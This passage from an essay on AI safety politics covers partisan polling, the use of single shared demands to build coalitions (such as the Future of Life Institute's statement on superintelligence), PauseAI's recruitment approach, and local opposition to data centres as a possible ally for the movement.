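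None of these questions is about catastrophe or safety testing. The essay on extinction messages cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, but does not split the figure by party. In the dial tests, conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation after hearing about the dangers, and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that the government could enforce the rules.

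It is too early to say whether the gap between the parties is growing, because these surveys all asked different questions rather than repeating the same one. AI has also had little chance to divide people, because few consider it important. Blue Rose Research ranked it only 29th out of 39 issues in importance in early 2026, although it had risen more than any other issue over the year.

The firm's tests of more than a thousand political videos show how AI safety could become partisan. Videos that discussed AI in populist terms raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One warned that AI would take most jobs and offered a plan that guaranteed everyone a new job, health care and housing. The Green New Deal made much the same promises, and the video did not mention losing control of AI. If Democrats campaign this way because it wins votes, Republicans will have a reason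 to oppose the whole package, and AI safety could be tied to it even if the movement adds no new demands.

### Joining people behind one demand

Several campaigns have united people with different worries about AI by making a single demand. The alliance against the moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, only had to agree that states should keep the power to legislate. It took no position on how states should use that power, so child safety advocates could want rules for chatbots and labour unions could want rules for employers. The states kept their power, but the alliance has not written a federal law.

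In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a more ambitious statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who worked for Barack Obama and Joe Biden. The preamble listed worries about jobs, freedom and national security as well as extinction, so signatories could have different reasons for wanting the same ban. The statement left out how governments would define superintelligence or enforce the ban. Like the House resolution on the nuclear freeze, it was easy to support because nobody had to give anything up.

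PauseAI US applies the same principle to membership. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that it welcomes people with any reason for concern, provided that they agree with its proposed solutions. This adds allies without changing the group's demand. De Simone, who came from environmental policy, says the group must avoid the partisan divide over climate "at all costs". Nobody appears to have measured how this approach has affected the group's membership, donations or alliances, and the same is true of AI safety groups that have added causes or demands. The best evidence about how a wider scope affects an organisation's money and members therefore still comes from groups like the Sierra Club.

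Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement's many groups work because they agree on one goal, to slow and reverse global warming. She was unsure whether people worried about AI could find a similar shared goal. Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI clauses, residents who oppose a data centre and researchers who write about superintelligence have little contact with one another. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, thinks an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the problem, and cites the argument over data centres' water use as an example.

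The opposition to data centres shows what such an alliance could gain. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 states were fighting projects by early 2026, twice as many as three months before. They stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. In Pennsylvania, a petition with about 1,800 signatures stopped one data centre, while PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people. This comparison exaggerates the difference in enthusiasm, because signing a petition is easier than going to a march, and local planning rules give residents a power over buildings that nobody has over the training of an AI model.

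Local groups that oppose data centres mostly want lower electricity bills, less noise and their landscape left alone. A company could satisfy them by building elsewhere, without making its models any safer. AI safety campaigners could offer to help these groups with planning disputes if they supported one further demand, such as independent safety tests. Engagious has tested something close to this bargain. Its script combined demands for safety tests, incident reports, an emergency "kill switch" and a stronger say for citizens over data centres. Both liberals and conservatives responded well to the script as a whole, but Engagious's tests could not show whether the data centre demand won over anyone who would not have supported the others.
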